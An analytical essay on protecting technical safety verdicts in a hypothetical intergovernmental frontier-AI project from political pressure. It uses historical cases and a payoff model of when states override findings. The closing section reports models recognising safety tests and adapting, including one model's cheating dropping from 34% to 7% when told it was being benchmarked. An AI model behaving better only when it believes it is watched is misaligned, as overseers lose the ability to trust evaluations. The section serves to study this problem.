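# Protecting technical safety findings from pressure by member states

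## Safety findings, political decisions and the ways states press on them

When several governments run or oversee a dangerous technology together, they usually divide the safety work between two bodies. A technical body (a committee, a secretariat or a regulator) examines the evidence and reports whether the next step is safe. A governing body, in which the member states vote, decides whether to take it. The arrangement comes under strain when the technical body reports that the step is unsafe and some governments want to take it anyway. Governments have faced this problem in medicines, aviation, fisheries, weapons inspection and disease outbreaks, and over the decades they have tried many kinds of rules to keep technical bodies reporting honestly and to make their reports hard to set aside.

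Artificial intelligence could produce a difficult version of the same problem. Suppose a group of governments sponsors and oversees a single programme to develop frontier AI, the most capable systems anyone can build. Such a joint AI project is hypothetical, but some proposals are specific. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the United States 52% of the votes and require two-thirds for major decisions such as deploying a model. The project's engineers want a scale-up, which means training or deploying a system substantially more capable than those the technical body has assessed. The technical body studies the plan, runs what tests it can, and reports that it cannot show that the system would pursue its intended goals and stay under human control. One member government, which may not dispute this finding, wants to proceed anyway because it believes that a rival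 outside the project is only months behind.

The technical body's report is a *finding*, a statement of what the evidence shows about a safety question. This finding is a *negative alignment verdict*. Alignment is the field's term for whether an AI system pursues its intended goals and stays under human control. The verdict means that nobody has shown that the system would not escape control. This is a weaker claim than that the system would escape, and a government in a hurry can dismiss it more easily.

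The *decision* is what the governments or their delegates then choose to do. To get from a finding to a decision, they need an *acceptance threshold*, the level of risk above which the project may not take a step. Governments have to set that level themselves, because no test can determine whether a 1% chance of losing control of a system is acceptable for the sake of staying ahead of a rival. They also need a *default rule* for what happens if they receive the finding and cannot agree. If the default is to stop, the government that wants to proceed has to win a vote; otherwise, the worried governments do.

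An *override* is a decision to act against a finding. It can be open, as when the governing body votes to train the system anyway. It can also come through a change to the rules, the question being assessed or the people assessing it, so that no adverse finding remains by the time of the vote. *Insulation* means the rules and practices that keep states from distorting a finding or easily overriding it.

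### Assessing a risk and deciding about it

The formal separation of safety findings from political decisions owes much to a dispute over chemicals in the United States. During the 1970s federal agencies began to regulate suspected causes of cancer, often on thin and indirect evidence. Critics in industry, science and public-interest groups bitterly disputed their rulings on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and attacked their methods for estimating risk. Congress asked for a study of whether to move the scientific work out of the agencies that wrote the rules. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, generally known as the Red Book.

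The Red Book defines *risk assessment* as the use of the factual base to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. An assessor asks whether a substance causes harm, how the probability of harm changes with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to, then describes the overall risk and its uncertainty. *Risk management* is the weighing of policy alternatives, which considers the results of the assessment together with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. The Red Book recommends that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two.

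The committee recognized that assessment involves some policy. At many points the data are incomplete and the assessor has to choose how to proceed, for instance by picking a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to settle them in advance through uniform guidelines, with some room for unusual evidence. It also wanted agencies to explain the choices in written assessments and have independent scientists review the important assessments.

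This part of the Red Book applies rather directly to AI. An evaluator who has seen a system behave well in tests must still infer how a more capable successor will behave in use, and no method for doing so is neutral. A government that can choose the method after seeing the test results can change the finding without altering any of the evidence.

The committee advised against moving risk assessment into a separate body, because the basic problem was sparse knowledge, which relocating the scientists would not fix. It also thought that a separate body would respond less well to regulators' needs, and that scientists and regulators ought to talk to each other. The National Research Council had compared several agencies and found no clear advantage of one structure over another, though it admitted that the comparisons were difficult and the judgment partly subjective. All of those agencies belonged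 to one national government, so the committee had no reason to consider what happens when the decision-makers are separate states and one of them stands to lose the most from an unwelcome finding.

### What the BSE inquiry found

Europe faced that situation with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle first detected in England in 1986. *The Perils of Committee Governance* (Krapohl and Zurek, 2006) describes how the European Union was supposed to handle it. The Scientific Veterinary Committee, a panel of experts, would give its opinion. The European Commission, the Union's executive, would then draft measures based on that opinion, and a committee of member states' representatives would vote on them.

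Britain had almost all the sick cattle and a large beef industry to lose. A working party set up by the British government in 1988 had judged that cattle would probably be a "dead-end host", meaning that the disease would not pass to people. This was an educated guess based on an analogy with a disease of sheep. Experimenters had already passed BSE to mice. The British agriculture ministry nevertheless presented the working party's report as settled science whenever anyone asked for stricter measures.

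The European Parliament opened an inquiry in July 1996 and reported in February 1997. It found that British experts had chaired and dominated the Scientific Veterinary Committee's working group on BSE, and that the committee "tended to reflect current thinking" at the British ministry. It also found that the Commission had tended to put managing the beef market ahead of consumers' health. Citing the inquiry, the trade publication Just Food reported that five of nine members were British, as were the Commission official who took the notes and, usually, the chairman. Just Food applies these numbers to the whole committee, but they fit better with the smaller working group, which Krapohl and Zurek say the British dominated.

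None of this broke the formal rules. A ministerial answer of January 1995, printed in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, lists six British members of the committee and adds that members "do not represent their respective member states". The working group was full of British experts because people thought they knew the disease best. The same could easily happen in a joint AI project. The country whose laboratories build the most capable systems will probably also have the most people qualified to assess them, and its government may have the most to lose from a pause.

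There is weak evidence of cruder pressure. In a press account carried by European Sources Online, an unnamed official alleges that the committee's membership changed after one controversial note. The account does not establish who wanted the change or why.

The consequences of the slow response are better documented. The Union adopted almost no measures on BSE between 1990 and 1994, while the disease peaked in Britain. Britain banned the feeding of meat and bone meal to cattle in 1988 but could still export the meal to other member states until 1990, and farmers in those states could legally feed it to cattle until 1994. Krapohl and Zurek count this gap among the major causes of the disease's spread across Europe. By the time they wrote, it had killed 154 people.

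The committee's opinions also gave the decision-makers a defence against blame. Ray MacSharry, a former commissioner, denied any cover-up in an interview reported in The Irish Times' *MacSharry to appear at BSE inquiry*, saying that the independent scientific committee had unanimously approved everything done in his time. Even if the votes were unanimous, as they may well have been, approval from a committee that shares a ministry's assumptions is weak evidence that a policy is safe, and it makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

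The inquiry was a political body, and its findings were contested. The Independent reported that the British agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, rejected the charges that Britain had failed to enforce its feed controls and had "blackmailed" the Union, and that the report enraged the Commission. Krapohl and Zurek inferred national influence from the states' interests, the voting rules and the resulting measures, without studying the deliberations inside the committees. Their evidence supports the general picture of national bargaining better than it supports any claim about what a particular expert said or was told to say.

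Their account also shows pressure in the opposite direction, toward more caution. In March 1996 the British public learned of a possible link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease, and within a week the Commission and the other member states had banned British cattle products. The ban protected consumers but also removed a competitor. When the Commission later eased it in light of inspections and new scientific opinions, France refused to comply and the Commission took it to court. A technical body is therefore not well insulated if it can resist only governments that want too little caution, since a state may also want more than the evidence supports.

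### The European reform

The European Parliament gave the European Commission until the end of 1997 to reform its procedures or face censure, according to The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*. The Commission placed the relevant scientific committees under its consumer protection department, away from the officials who managed farm markets. Its *Commission Decision of 23 July 1997 setting up Scientific Committees* made excellence, independence and transparency the principles of scientific advice. The Commission recruited the new members through an open international call.

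The larger change came with the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), which created the European Food Safety Authority. It defines risk management as "distinct from risk assessment", much as the Red Book does. But the Union also gave the assessors their own organisation, which the American committee had advised against. The difference makes sense because the American committee was mostly worried about thin data and muddled reasoning, whereas the European inquiry had found a scientific committee echoing one government.

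Several provisions directly address the BSE findings. Independent scientists sit on the authority's panels and declare their interests every year and at each meeting. Commission officials may attend and clarify points but may not try to influence the discussion. The authority can issue opinions on its own initiative. It must publish opinions immediately after adoption, including any minority view, and it may never keep a conclusion about foreseeable health effects confidential.

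The rules for the authority's management board have since given some influence back to the member states. In 2002 the board had fourteen members, whom the Council (the member states' ministers) chose from a Commission list, plus one Commission representative, and no seat was reserved for any nationality. Under the European Union law in force in January 2026, every member state nominates a voting member. The board still appoints the scientists on the panels, so states have more say over who assesses the risk. The same law now also explicitly forbids states to give those scientists instructions incompatible with their tasks or with the authority's independence.

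### Eight routes of pressure

BSE involved a few of the ways in which a state can press on a finding. A fuller list looks like this:

- A state can shape the question, for example by asking whether a system is proven dangerous when the evidence can only settle whether anyone has shown it to be safe.
- It can choose the people or remove them, as the member states of the chemical weapons organisation did when they dismissed its director-general in 2002.
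- It can withhold money, which weakens the technical body without contesting any particular finding.
- It can withhold evidence that only it holds, or feed the assessors a favourable selection.
- It can delay the finding until the project has spent the money and finished the training run.
- It can keep the finding secret, so that other governments or the public never learn that there was a warning.
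- It can override the finding openly and accept whatever that costs.
- It can leave the arrangement and take the step alone.

Ordinary contact between governments and experts can look like some of these forms of pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. It warns that heavy government involvement can ruin scientific credibility and that complete isolation can leave findings irrelevant to policy. States disagreed about how much involvement to allow when they negotiated the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and richer countries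 strongly opposed any such channel.

Insulation is meant to keep findings honest and to ensure that governments face consequences for overriding them, and a design can achieve one aim without the other. Governments may ignore a technical body's advice without consequences even if it has secure funding, independent experts and full publication. The 2002 food law partly fits this pattern, since decision-makers must take the authority's opinions into account but may weigh other legitimate factors against them. Krapohl and Zurek also considered the authority institutionally weak, and therefore doubted that it would prevent another crisis. Some arrangements add a duty to give reasons, which legally requires decision-makers to explain any departure from a finding. The Commission has this duty when it departs from the European Medicines Agency's advice.

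BSE was closer to the opposite failure. If MacSharry's account is right, nobody overrode the scientific committee, but its approval did little good because its opinions already leaned towards one ministry's view. Making findings binding would not have helped and might have made things worse, because a government that can no longer easily set a finding aside has more to gain from influencing who writes it.

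## When a state gains by overriding a negative alignment verdict

A government will try to influence or override a technical body only if it expects to gain. A small payoff model gives a rough idea of when that happens, and so of how much pressure the body's protections must withstand.

Suppose the technical body has issued a negative alignment verdict and one member state is deciding whether to push the scale-up through anyway. Its choice depends on five quantities:

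- *p*, its belief that scaling up now ends in catastrophe
- *L*, its loss if that happens
- *G*, its gain from scaling up now if no catastrophe follows
- *q*, the chance that a rival gets there first during a delay
- *D*, its loss if the rival does

If the state scales up, its expected payoff is (1 − p)G − pL. If it waits, its expected payoff is −qD. It therefore does better by overriding when

p < (G + qD) / (G + L)

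The right-hand side is the highest chance of catastrophe that the state will accept. It rises with the gain and with the fear of a rival, and falls as the loss grows.

Suppose G is 10, D is 50 and L is 1,000. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. If no rival could get there first, q is 0 and the cut-off is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If a rival has an even chance of getting there first, q is 0.5 and the cut-off is 35/1,010, or about 3.5%. A state that puts the danger at 2% would therefore wait in the first case and scale up in the second.

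### How far a verdict moves the state

A safety finding mostly affects p, and the size of the effect depends on how much more likely the technical body is to issue a negative verdict when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose the state starts with odds of catastrophe of 2 to 98 and thinks a negative verdict is four times as likely if the danger is real. The verdict raises the odds to 8 to 98, a probability of about 7.5%. That is above the 3.5% cut-off, so the state waits. Now suppose the state thinks other governments have captured the body, and puts the ratio at only 1.5. The odds rise to 3 to 98, or about 3%, and the state overrides the verdict.

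| Case | Cut-off | State's belief | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, no verdict | 1% | 2% | Waits |
| Even chance of a rival, no verdict | 3.5% | 2% | Scales up |
| Same, credible verdict | 3.5% | 7.5% | Waits |
| Same, verdict from a body it thinks captured | 3.5% | 3% | Overrides |
| Same, credible verdict, leaders count only L = 100 | 32% | 7.5% | Overrides |

How much a negative verdict persuades a state depends on who the state thinks has captured the body. A government keen to scale up will discount the verdict if it suspects that more cautious members, or members who want to hold it back, got the wording they wanted. If the keen government has itself captured the body, a negative verdict would be very persuasive, but the body would rarely issue one. What happened with BSE is closer to this second failure.

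In the last row of the table, leaders count only a tenth of the loss, as they might if they leave out deaths in other countries, later generations, or anything that would happen after they leave office. The cut-off then rises to about 32%, and a credible verdict makes no difference. A verdict would stop such a government only if it were about 23 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. When leaders count the full loss, a ratio of about 1.8 is enough.

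The credibility of the finding, the fear of rivals and the way leaders count losses each influence whether a state overrides a negative verdict. Insulating the experts from political pressure mainly affects credibility. Secure tenure, for example, can persuade a government that a verdict is honest, but it provides no information about a rival's data centres.

Insulation can also impose a penalty for an override, for instance by forcing a government to defend it in public. The model subtracts this penalty from the payoff from scaling up. A penalty of 6 would be enough to stop the state that distrusts the verdict. Stopping the leaders who count only a tenth of the loss would take a penalty of about 27, nearly three times the gain from scaling up.

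The 2% starting belief may be much too low. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 15%, a state that counts the full loss waits even without a verdict. A state that counts a tenth of the loss scales up if there is no verdict or a distrusted one, which raises its belief to about 21%, but waits after a credible one, which raises it to about 41%. Credibility matters most when a state's belief is already fairly near its cut-off.

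### When the rival's failure is also a catastrophe

The model so far assumes that if the rival gets there first, the rival's system stays under the rival's control. That is generous, because a rival in a hurry is unlikely to have solved a problem that the joint project could not. If the rival's system carries the same risk p, and its failure would cost the waiting state the same L, the cut-off becomes

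(G + qD) / (G + L − q(L − D))

If there is an even chance that a rival will go ahead (q = 0.5), the cut-off is about 6.5% instead of 3.5%. The credible verdict, at 7.5%, is only just above that, and once q passes about 0.54 the state gains by overriding it. When q reaches 1 the cut-off is 100%, because a state that is sure its rival will go ahead expects the same danger either way and may as well try to win.

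Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar result from a more elaborate model of two players deciding when to deploy. The loss from a catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out of the condition that sets the timing. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter them, and it widens the range of conditions under which they deploy despite a negative expected result. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

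Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their game, two states each choose to race or to pause, and both pause out of self-interest if losing control is costly enough compared with the prize. When that cost is in a middle range, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but fears pausing alone. Much of the difference between the two models comes from what they assume about the rival. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate by default, because the race has already begun, while Roussel and colleagues let the rival respond to the same danger. In the simple model, a larger loss still deters when q is well below 1, so a government's estimate of whether its rival would also stop matters a great deal.

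Tan proposes two remedies, sharing the prize and imposing liability for unsafe deployment. Sharing the prize would lower D, since a state loses less by coming second if the winner has to share. It would also reduce the gain from coming first.

### Why member states want different things

Governments in the same project can fully agree with a finding and still want opposite decisions. A second state might also put the danger at 2% and count the full loss of 1,000, but have a G of 2, a D of 20 and a q of 0.2. Its cut-off is about 0.6%, so it wants to wait while the first state wants to go ahead. If the project goes ahead, the second state faces the same risk of catastrophe as the first for a fifth of the gain.

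Differences like these are likely. The gain will be larger for a state that owns more of the project, and under Forethought's proposal the United States would own more than three times as much as the other founding members combined. Estimates of q will differ because governments have different intelligence about the rival and trust that intelligence to different degrees. A catastrophe would cross borders, and leaders may differ in how much weight they give to harm in other countries.

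D is especially hard to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a fear that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defences able to stop every missile. Other analysts are less worried. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for a lower estimate of the benefits of racing, partly because a competitor can close much of the gap by stealing a model or by training its own system on the leader's outputs.

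*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, which is a reason to set D below L. If a government thought the two equally bad and there were an even chance of a rival, it would accept a risk of about 50%.

The first state therefore has a reason to push for a softer finding even if it privately believes the negative one. The other members can cite a negative verdict to justify voting no, and a softer one might persuade some of them to vote yes.

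### What governments and laboratories say about rivals

Public statements in late 2026 suggest that both governments and companies take the fear of a rival seriously. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported on a White House summit on 24 September, where Donald Trump argued for unfettered development to keep the American edge and Xi Jinping said AI development should always be "under human control". The two leaders still agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a formal dialogue would meet by November. Such talks lower q only if they lead each government to expect restraint from the other.

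The laboratories have moved towards slowing down, but mostly not towards stopping. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also warned that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's G includes its commercial returns, so its cut-off may be higher than the public would want.

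In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a fairly clear statement of the model's reasoning, with a large D and a p that the company thinks it can keep low.

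Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

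OpenAI's leaders have proposed something closer to a common rule. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to AI capability, with safeguards required before each step up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written in response to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf, offers to collaborate on shared measures but identifies drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. An agreement will do little to reassure anyone if a rival can improve a model in ways the agreed measure doesn't capture.

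### Whether pooling development weakens the motive

A joint project might reduce the fear of rivals by turning some of them into partners. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues this for a coalition of democracies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Members would pool their resources and agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. That could give the project a larger lead than any one country would have, and at least a short monopoly, which would give it time to pause. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Non-member countries could share in the profits if they did not train frontier models themselves, a form of Tan's prize-sharing.

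Forethought also gives reasons for doubt. Its project would be less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and excluding it could cause racing or conflict. More participating governments could make it harder to keep models secure, and bureaucracy could let competitors catch up. The author has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

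The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the worry about China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. A project in which the United States holds most of the votes could look much the same to China. Another work cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even with wartime security.

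The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, and that only a halt to development is adequate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject a joint development project because nobody yet knows how to align such a system. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They want an agreement that covers every country, led by the United States and China, and they expect a halt might have to last decades.

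A halt would not remove the temptation to override either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A state considering whether to override a verdict makes the same calculation, except that here the rival is hidden. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign. They accept that a cautious, globally monitored project might be among the conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions, so their objection to a joint project is partly about when it should start.

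Much of the dispute is about how long the project would need to wait. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique (CA23, 2026), suggests that Anthropic would have a lead of less than a month to use for a pause. If its closest competitors are other American companies, pooling their work could extend that lead to about the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. That would make a delay of two or three months much easier to accept. In the first version of the model, a state with q at 0.1 has a cut-off of about 1.5%, so at a belief of 2% it would wait even without a verdict.

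A six-month lead is little help if alignment takes years. Lifland thinks it will, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough. He would pause AI research now and push for an international agreement, resuming only if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. On that view, a project without China could keep q low for one short delay, but its members would face growing pressure to override if the technical body kept returning the same verdict.

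## Writing the question the technical body must answer

A government that wants a favourable verdict may find it easier to choose the question than to argue with the answer. "Is this system safe enough to train?" combines the question of how likely the system is to escape human control with the question of how much of that risk is worth taking. Evidence can help answer the first, but governments have to settle the second themselves. In October 2026 Sam Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*), but many people would set a different limit on acceptable harm.

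If governments set the acceptance threshold, the technical body only has to estimate the risk. Philosophers of science have argued for seventy years about whether scientists can do even this without making value judgements of their own.

### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that scientists can't avoid value judgments when accepting hypotheses in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before setting off the first bomb, that it wouldn't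 start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The chance of going wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called *inductive risk*.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability, and whoever has to act can weigh the consequences. This is close to what a joint AI project would ask of its technical body. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%.

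Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointed to choices that scientists make long before they report a probability. One of her cases was dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. Some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it benign risks leaving people exposed to a carcinogen. Any probability that someone later calculates from the counts depends on these judgements.

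AI evaluators face the same problem. Suppose a model under test copies a password file it didn't need for its task. The evaluator can count this as an escape attempt, a clumsy shortcut or nothing significant, and the choice will change the final estimate.

Douglas's argument seems right, and it means that no technical body can be wholly neutral. But governments can do much of the weighing in advance. Besides the acceptance threshold, they can set a *rule for doubt* for how the technical body should treat uncertain estimates and borderline evidence. The Red Book's "risk assessment policy" was an early version of this. Nobody can list every borderline case beforehand, so the assessors will keep some discretion, but governments would make the largest choices and have to answer for them.

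### How the rule for doubt decides the verdict

Suppose the governments set the threshold at a 1% chance of losing control, and the technical body reports that the chance is between 0.5% and 6%. Whether the system passes depends on which figure the governments compare with the threshold.

| Figure compared with 1% | Value | Verdict | Effect of a wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.5% | Pass | A pass becomes easier |
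| Midpoint | 3.25% | Fail | Depends on which end moves |
| Upper bound | 6% | Fail | A pass becomes harder |

Even "midpoint" is ambiguous. The ordinary average of the two ends is 3.25%, but an assessor who thinks in ratios would take the square root of their product, about 1.7%. Both figures fail here, but if the threshold were 2%, only one would pass.

A lower-bound rule lets the project go ahead until someone shows that the system is too dangerous, while an upper-bound rule makes it wait until someone shows that the system is safe enough. A negative alignment verdict means only that nobody has shown the system to be under control, so it can't stop the project unless the governments have chosen something like the upper-bound rule.

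The two rules also give the engineers different incentives. If the lower bound decides, they gain by keeping evidence from the technical body, because a body that had learned nothing would report a range of 0% to 100% and have to pass every system. If the upper bound decides, they gain by supplying evidence, since little else will bring the 6% down. A lower-bound rule may also react too slowly. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned, in a release covered in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that clear evidence of danger could arrive too late to act on.

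The upper bound is also open to pressure, because an assessor can nearly always imagine something worse, and a state that wants to hold the others back can press for a wider range. The rule therefore has to specify how sure assessors must be of the range they report. Assessors who are 90% sure of a range of 0.5% to 6% might be 50% sure of a range of 1.2% to 3%. Their beliefs would be the same whichever range they reported, but the system would fail even the lower-bound test if they reported the narrower one.

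All this has to happen before the result is known. In the payoff model, one state would accept a risk of up to 3.5% and the other only 0.6%. Once they have seen the range, the first will argue for judging by the lower bound and the second for judging by the upper, and choosing the rule amounts to choosing the verdict. Writing the rule early doesn't make anyone impartial, since an eager government already knows that the lower bound is lenient. But it would have to argue for leniency towards every future system, including those that its partners' laboratories propose, without knowing whether the choice of rule will ever matter. It wouldn't matter for a range of 0.1% to 0.8%, which passes under all of these rules, or for a range of 2% to 9%, which fails under all of them. If a government later wants a different rule, everyone can see that it is asking for an override.

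A threshold of "a 1% chance of losing control" is too vague. The governments have to state the period it covers, because a system with a 0.5% chance of escaping in any one year has an almost 5% chance of escaping within ten. They also have to decide whether the limit applies to each scale-up or to the whole programme. Ten scale-ups that each carry a 1% risk have a combined risk of about 9.6%.

### Who controls the wording

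Someone still has to write the finding, and governments can press for changes to every sentence of it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization avoids much of this pressure by leaving member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Its stations around the world detect seismic waves and sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna uses the signals to produce bulletins listing each event's time, place and size. It also screens out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear, using kinds of measurement that the treaty's negotiators listed in advance.

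In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said that a station had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, but that they were too weak for the data alone to establish the cause. This finding gave neither government a reason to change its position.

Governments have little reason to pressure analysts who don't deliver verdicts. This arrangement suits seismology, where many countries have their own experts. In a joint AI project, most members would lack people who can interpret raw test results from a frontier model, and would probably rely on the member whose laboratories built it. They would need a technical body that draws conclusions, as nuclear inspectors do when they report whether they could verify a state's declarations.

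The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments much more control over the wording. Their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while scientists attend to object to anything the underlying chapters don't support. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). They found that government review and approval mostly added text and lengthened the summaries of the panel's fifth assessment by 17% to 53%.

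Some of the deletions were important, though. At the 2014 Berlin session on cutting emissions, delegates struck out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some middle-income countries feared that others would use the figures against them in treaty talks. Robert Stavins, a lead author on international cooperation, complained afterwards that delegates had removed almost 75% of the text on that subject because any passage that made even one government uncomfortable had to be cut. The material remained in the underlying report, but few ministers are likely to have read it there.

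More recent disputes have been about whether and when a text will appear. In Lima in October 2025, governments again failed to agree on a timetable for the climate panel's next reports. Many wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, but others objected that the schedule would be too tight for developing countries. That autumn, delegates to a similar UN assessment, the Global Environment Outlook, could not agree on a summary, partly because the United States, Saudi Arabia and others objected to passages on fossil fuels. The scientists' report came out in December without one. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave the climate panel.

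Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to disown a sentence later. For an alignment finding, the risk seems to outweigh that benefit, because if approval required consensus, a single state that wanted the scale-up could veto a negative verdict.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, leaves the text to its writers. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Britain and the European Union, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. The United States backed the first edition but declined to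 back the second.

That independence protects the report's answers better than its choice of questions. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. After consultation, the 2026 edition dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers. There is no sign that any of them distorted the text. The larger weakness is that a government can withdraw its support with few consequences, and no specific response is required when the writers reach an alarming conclusion.

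A joint AI project could borrow from all of these. Governments could negotiate the question, the threshold and the rule for doubtful cases line by line, and settle them before testing starts. The assessors would then write the finding alone and give every member the data behind it. Governments that disagreed could publish their comments next to the finding but could not change it.

### Tests that the model may recognise

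An AI model that notices it is being tested may give the answers that evaluators expect, and small inconsistencies in the test's data can be enough for it to notice. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI has found this trend in its own newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

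The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, has reached a similar view. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

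A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently. Anthropic tried to separate suspicion from its effects by examining Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated audits and scoring each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The model reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent predecessors. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The cut-off at 6 is also a choice of the kind that Douglas described, and moving it would change the 43% figure.

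One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release model, a task on which it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a project's limit on cheating were 10%, the new model would pass with the sentence and fail without it.

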